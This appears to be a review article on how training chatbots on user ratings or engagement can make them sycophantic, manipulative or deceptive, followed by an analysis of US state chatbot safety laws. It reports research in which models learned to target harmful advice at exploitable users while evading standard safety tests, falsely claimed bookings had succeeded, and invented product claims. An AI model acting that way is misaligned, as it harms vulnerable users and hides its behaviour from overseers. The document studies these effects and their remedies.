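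Suppose users give 1 point to a reply they like and 0 to one they don't, and that 2% of them like only harmful encouragement while the rest like only sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A model that gives harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to the rest earns 1.00. The harm doesn't lower its score, because the users it harms like the replies they get.

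Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Scores often barely changed after training, even when all of a model's users had rewarded harmful replies, and did not change when 2% had. The tests used general prompts, without the cues that triggered the behaviour. The developer could have examined conversations like those used in training, but outsiders usually can't. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which might have reassured a developer who read it.

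Experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, gave similar results. All of these models are small and old by current standards, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on a model's size, and a more capable model should be better at predicting what each user will reward.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text.

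The researchers used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write the version that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the reasons the audience gave. GPT-4o then checked new texts against the original product description, biography or article. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Market | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before | After |
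|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models were instructed to stay truthful, but false claims increased in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

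El and Zou's abstract overstates the pattern. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports for social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts, while disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 29%. The abstract also pairs Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from a different training method, text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

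Each percentage is based on 1,024 texts, so the number of Llama's pitches with false product claims rose from about 23 to 27, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen's false social media posts rose from 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and education instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and false product claims rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. The experiments show that training for an audience's approval can increase deception without anyone asking for it, but they do not show that it always does.

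### What simulated audiences can establish

Simulation lets researchers study how a chatbot changes when trained on feedback that they could not ethically collect, such as gratitude from real drug users whom it has encouraged to keep using. If the chatbot learns to manipulate, the researchers know that the training caused it because they can compare it with the same model before training.

Researchers can't learn from simulated users how many real people would reward manipulation. Some simulated users tried something harmful and enjoyed it because Williams and colleagues had written them that way. Simulated shoppers are language models, and they may favor a style that human shoppers don't care about.

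El and Zou checked this last point by showing people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the sales gain would carry over to people, but it doesn't show whether the deception would last, because the participants never received the product. A real buyer could find out that the watch case wasn't silicone and leave a bad review. Training on reviews would then penalise that lie, but it would still reward false claims that customers can't check.

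### Flattering advice and willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effect of flattery on people. They first measured flattery in 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51% of the time.

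A third set of prompts described harmful or dishonest actions. Among replies that took a clear side, the average endorsement rate was 47%. The large majority of replies took no clear side, and a typical model explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the actions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined being the writer in one of the forum disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of flattering replies on two seven-point scales.

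| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who got flattering replies apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed the effect on people's judgment.

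People rated the quality of the flattering replies 9–15% higher. In both the live chat and the first experiment, they were 13% more inclined to use the same model again. A firm that trained its chatbot on ratings, or judged it by return visits, would therefore have a reason to keep the flattery.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told the comparison chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore arise because this chatbot pushed people to apologise whatever they had done, and because most people would rather return to an adviser who doesn't condemn them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who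 was at fault in the real disputes, so some people may have been right not to apologise.

### A more reassuring result

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made with and without AI advice. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or invest in shares. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

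The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

Slanted advice can still be informative, because more than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning and people who expect flattery can discount it. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. The extra-sycophantic version made people's decisions converge less than the ordinary one did, but their decisions were no further apart than if they had decided alone.

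People also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattery, but they compared flattery with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with more. If both studies are right, demand peaks at a moderate level of flattery, so a firm has little commercial reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic than it is now but could lose users by making it much less so.

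These decisions had at most a few dollars at stake, and people care much more about whether they owe a sister an apology. The average could also hide harm to a small minority. If 2% of people were as easy to exploit as the simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' model targeted, the experiment would have included about 30 such people.

### A month of daily use

Both studies of advice measured people's reactions within about an hour. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

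These design differences had small effects. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, they scored 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one. Discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence.

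An engaging voice may cause harm by prolonging conversations. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, 42% more than with text. If longer use causes some of the harm among heavier users, adjusting for time spent hides this effect.

The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain why loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, adds that participants received $100 for completing the study. Average use was about five minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

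*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of much heavier users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may have prolonged these conversations, or people who were already attached may have been more likely to start a romance. In either case, a reward model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue would give higher scores to romantic replies.

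### DarkBench

Benchmarks can test finished models for manipulation without knowing how their developers trained them. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products;
- user retention, or trying to become the user's friend, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is;
- sycophancy;
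- anthropomorphism, or implying that the chatbot is a person;
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation;
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it.

Three language models checked replies from 14 models for the behaviour each prompt was meant to provoke, and found it in 48% of replies on average. The table shows the average results for each developer's models.

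| Developer | Models | All six behaviours | User retention | Brand bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 33% | 64% | 19% | 3% |
| Google | 3 | 52% | 84% | 32% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 53% | 80% | 52% | 15% |
| Mistral | 2 | 58% | 79% | 5% | 28% |
| Meta | 1 | 61% | 97% | 26% | 24% |

Models from the same developer had similar overall rates, which suggests that developers' choices matter and that competition didn't force every firm to the same rate. The rates would be lower in everyday use, because the prompts were written to provoke bad behavior. The user retention score doesn't measure whether users stayed longer.

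Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the models' replies alone can't show intent. A model may recommend ChatGPT because web pages in its training data recommended it, and Mistral's models may have shown little brand bias only because they had learned little about Mistral. The judging was also somewhat biased, since the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini models.

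### Whether current models are better

Researchers used to test for the crudest form of sycophancy by checking whether a model would accept a false premise or abandon a correct answer when the user objected. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or near zero on such tests for four recent models, and takes this as a sign that the tests have become too easy.

Sycophancy is still common in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press each model over five messages. In an example illustrating their scoring, a frustrated team lead wants to accuse a colleague, without evidence, of missing a deadline on purpose. A model fails if it gives in to the pressure or flatters the user in a way the evidence doesn't support.

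Among eight current models, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the time. Of all failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The failure rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversations, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one.

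Comparisons across model generations show no steady decline in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) finds that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

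A model's score can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer service and found the reverse of the pattern of good and bad behaviour that another group had found two months earlier. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) indicates that results from the developer service may not apply to the app that most people use.

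It is harder to say whether chatbots have become less engagement-seeking, because newer benchmarks measure different behaviours from DarkBench. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) counts cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and prompts to come back, unless the user asked for a companion. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports how often assistants end their first reply with an offer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 66.7% of the time, while the rates for all the other assistants lay between 21.4% and 35.2%. In the benchmark's simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 had both the most satisfied users and the most users who gave up.

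Offering to draft a letter the user has just asked about is often helpful, so such offers aren't proof of manipulation. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates of dark patterns in DarkBench, and its chatbot has no ads, but a developer can do well on one measure of engagement-seeking and have the highest rate on another.

### Tested remedies

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, but these did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

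The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage the user from travelling, which the filter was worse at recognising.

Instructions can reduce sycophancy without retraining. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3%. But the models became colder, and more often ignored or dismissed fears and hurt that users had mentioned. The researchers then wrote a third set of instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

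| Model | Sycophancy with ordinary instructions | With instructions for accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 25% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 8% |

None of the four became colder. The researchers had adjusted the instructions to do well on their own benchmark, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Still, if users complain that an honest chatbot is cold, as ChatGPT users did about GPT-5, a firm could try instructions like these instead of bringing back the flattery, and run an A/B test to see whether people return as often.

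Pulipaka and colleagues write that no training remedy for sycophancy is yet established, and they cite research in which models became sycophantic even after training on carefully filtered data. They advise against using their own benchmark as a training target, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge instead of becoming more honest.

A company that supplies models can also refuse to train them for some purposes. OpenAI rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through its service. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

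Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. If users gave their ratings later, they could penalise a lie about a booking, but they would not penalise harmful advice they were still grateful for. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than shorter training. They expect better methods of training on long conversations to make manipulation more effective, since the model would have more opportunities to influence the person giving the rating. A later judgment would be safer if it came partly from a source the chatbot could not easily influence, such as a clinician.

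## Laws on companion chatbots and assistants

A firm that voluntarily removes flattery from its chatbot can restore it when usage falls, unless a law forbids it. In the United States, state legislatures have passed such laws, but Congress has not. Twelve states had some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

California and New York passed the first chatbot laws in 2025. Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026 with rules on how chatbots hold children's attention. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares these two laws with California's. California and New York then each passed a second, stricter law in September and October.

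| Law | In force | Main rules on prolonged use | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Notice every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | For minors, break reminders and bans on variable rewards and guilt | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
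| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | For minors, a ban on eight kinds of manipulation | State consumer-protection law, including private lawsuits |
| New York, S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | For minors, bans on flattery and simulated friendship | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 (main duties) | For minors, default time limits and no push notifications | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can also sue |

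States define companion chatbots differently. California's definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Gluck notes that this may include general assistants. Oregon's covers only chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. A firm could therefore avoid Oregon's rules by dropping the unprompted questions, which would also make its chatbot less clingy. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, except narrow tools for purposes such as customer service.

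### Notices and crisis referrals

The 2025 laws mostly concern what a chatbot must tell its users. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires any firm offering a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows are minors, the firm must also provide break reminders and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

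New York's first law requires crisis referrals too, and a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours after that. The governor's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, describes this as a way to "interrupt extended use". But the notice doesn't have to mention how long the user has been chatting or suggest a break.

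A reminder after three hours of use comes too late to affect most people. Even TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. California's law also doesn't define continuous use, so a short pause might reset the three-hour count.

ChatGPT missed many crisis referrals in Common Sense Media's August 2026 retest, more than seven months after SB 243 took effect. This suggests that a firm can have a protocol and still miss many people in danger. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, which requires a protocol but not a perfect record. The main duties of the other four laws haven't begun, so nobody can measure their effects yet.

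### Rules on holding attention

An earlier version of SB 243 went further and would have required firms to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. That requirement would plausibly have covered Chai's method of choosing the replies most likely to make users write back.

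Legislators removed that rule. Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, according to a California Legislature analysis. CalMatters (2025) reports that a technology trade group that had opposed the bill then supported it, while child-safety groups turned against it.

Oregon and Washington revived parts of the idea for minors. Oregon's law bars variable rewards or affirmations used to "reinforce behavior or maximize engagement". Both states prohibit a chatbot from acting distressed or lonely when a minor tries to leave. Washington also bans excessive praise meant to prolong use, reminders to come back for emotional support, and appeals to spend money to keep the relationship going. A chatbot with Ani's instructions to be jealous and possessive would probably break several of these rules if it talked to a minor.

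But the rules on goodbyes may not cover the tactic that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Oregon's rule on guilt and sympathy wouldn't apply. Washington's ban on statements designed to discourage breaks might, if a court decided that the hint was designed to do that.

California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, sets firmer limits. By default, users under 18 can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a firm's companions, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off by default, and only a parent can change these settings.

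Time limits directly reduce the incentive to prolong use, because a firm gains nothing from a feature that would keep a child talking past the limit. But firms still have an incentive to increase use up to that limit. A firm could raise a teenager's use from 20 minutes a day to 100, in two sessions, without exceeding either limit. SB 1119 also bars firms from targeting ads using personal information from a child's chats, but it allows ads related to products the child shows interest in during the session. Firms could therefore still show more ads in longer conversations.

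New York's second law comes closest to explicitly banning firms from weakening safeguards to increase engagement. It prohibits outputs to minors that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. However, the law doesn't specify those guardrails, so it does little to constrain a firm whose guardrails are already weak. The penalties may matter more, because they could make breaking the law unprofitable even if it increased usage. A court can make a firm give up profits from a violation and destroy any algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data.

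None of the six laws stops a firm from setting a usage target or training a chatbot on whether users return. They mostly ban particular tactics that such training might produce. A chatbot trained on retention could switch to a tactic that no state has listed, much as Williams and colleagues' model switched tactics after filtering. The bans protect only minors, so an adult like the Belgian man who used Chai would get little from these laws beyond notices and crisis referrals.

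### Age checks and privacy

California's first law protects minors only when the firm knows their age. Oregon's also applies when the firm has reason to believe that a user is a minor. New York's second law requires a firm to check that users are adults before offering them the prohibited features. Until the attorney general's more detailed rules take effect, a user's own claim to be an adult won't count as a check. That should make it harder for children to get the adult version of a chatbot by entering a false date of birth.

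The objection to age checks is that adults will have to prove their age to companies that also hold their most private conversations. New York's answer is to require firms to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the firm, and to delete the information immediately, with narrow legal exceptions. Law professor Peter Ormerod thinks age checks can protect privacy, but says doing this well "is not easy" (quoted in Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

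SB 1119 lets firms avoid age checks by applying its child protections to all users. This is the best option for privacy, but a firm that chose it would have to limit adults' use as well. Firms that depend on adults who use their products heavily will probably prefer to check ages.

### Audits, reports and a gap in California

From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. Oregon and Washington require firms to publish similar counts. These counts will be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that more users are in distress or that chatbots have become better at detecting it. None of the laws requires a firm to publish its usage targets or the results of tests on safeguards it rejected. That kind of evidence showed why Instagram delayed private accounts for teenagers.

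SB 1119 brings back the outside audits that legislators had cut from SB 243. Large firms must complete their first audit by 2029, and the public will see only a summary. Firms with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which addresses the objection that audits would burden small companies but also exempts companies with risky products. At the rate of its best month, Character.AI would have had about $64 million in annual revenue, so it would have been exempt despite its 20 million monthly users. Smaller firms must still assess risks and follow the time limits.

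SB 1119 also appears to leave a six-month gap in protection. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so the deletion would probably take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws do. The replacement duties don't begin until 1 July 2027. In between, firms may have no duty under either law to remind minors to take breaks, though the general requirement for a suicide protocol remains.

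The duty to alert parents is also weaker than it sounds. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that firms must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text of the law, a firm that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the firm knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

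OpenAI supported SB 1119. The company already had many of the required protections in ChatGPT for Teens, so complying may cost it less than it would cost a rival that hasn't built them. The law would also prevent competitors from attracting teenagers by offering fewer limits.

### Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and China

The House of Representatives has passed a package of children's online-safety bills. Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four other bills in August 2026, with provisions on addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Two further bipartisan bills deal specifically with chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act addresses children's emotional dependence on them (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The other, from Senators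 Kim and Husted, would bar them from romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In mid-November senators still hoped to attach online-safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and test for harm to children. The orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC can compel answers without suing, so the inquiry could reveal the internal evidence that Character.AI's settlements kept private.

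China's internet regulator proposed a more direct rule in December 2025, in draft measures on human-like interactive AI. The draft would prohibit firms from making it a design goal to induce addiction or replace users' social lives, and would require them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The six American laws do not regulate firms' design goals. To enforce the ban against a firm that denied having such a goal, officials would need to examine its training targets and internal tests.

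### The New Mexico order

Huamani and Schuettler report that Judge Biedscheid's August 2026 order against Meta includes restrictions on its AI chatbots. The order also limits minors to 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms, or about three hours a day. Meta had voluntarily suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, so the order's main advantage over that suspension is that Meta can't reverse it alone.

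The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta, which plans to appeal. Many of the order's terms depend on identifying children, which is difficult because federal privacy law restricts collecting data from those under 13.

### Free speech and useful companionship

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed SB 243's original ban on unpredictable rewards. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes the group's argument that the ban restricted speech and would face strict scrutiny. Under that test, the state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, especially adults, could experience.

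Limiting the later bans to minors partly answers this objection. Time limits and notification settings are probably easier to defend than bans on flattery or romance, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. New York's law is more open to challenge. Gluck told ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A firm that can't tell may exclude minors altogether. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement from the Business Council, a New York business group, predicts that the law would in effect ban minors from useful tools.

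Vague or broad rules can also make chatbots less safe. New York prohibits chatbots from using information about a minor's health or well-being from an earlier session. Read literally, the rule could stop a chatbot from recognising that a teenager who seems sad today talked about suicide yesterday. California avoids this problem because its default limit on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety.

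Some lonely teenagers may lose helpful support under these laws. The Washington State Legislature acknowledged in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) that companions may offer accessible emotional support. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to broad bans, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules. California's time limits would not necessarily remove the benefit that De Freitas and colleagues measured, because the daily sessions in their study were much shorter than the limits. New York's ban on simulated relationships is more likely to remove that benefit if users need such a relationship to feel heard.

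### Product liability and Section 230

Courts can also hold firms responsible under older laws. In Garcia's case against Character.AI, Judge Conway's ruling allowed product-liability claims over missing safeguards. But it was an early ruling by one trial judge, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. It covers a social network when a user posts something defamatory. It fits a chatbot's reply less well, because the firm's own model generates the text. In a non-binding remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection.

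A firm could reply that the user's prompt shaped the answer, or that another user wrote the character's instructions. The second argument is stronger for an app like Character.AI, where users create many of the characters, than for Ani, whose instructions xAI wrote. That argument also wouldn't explain why a firm had no age check.
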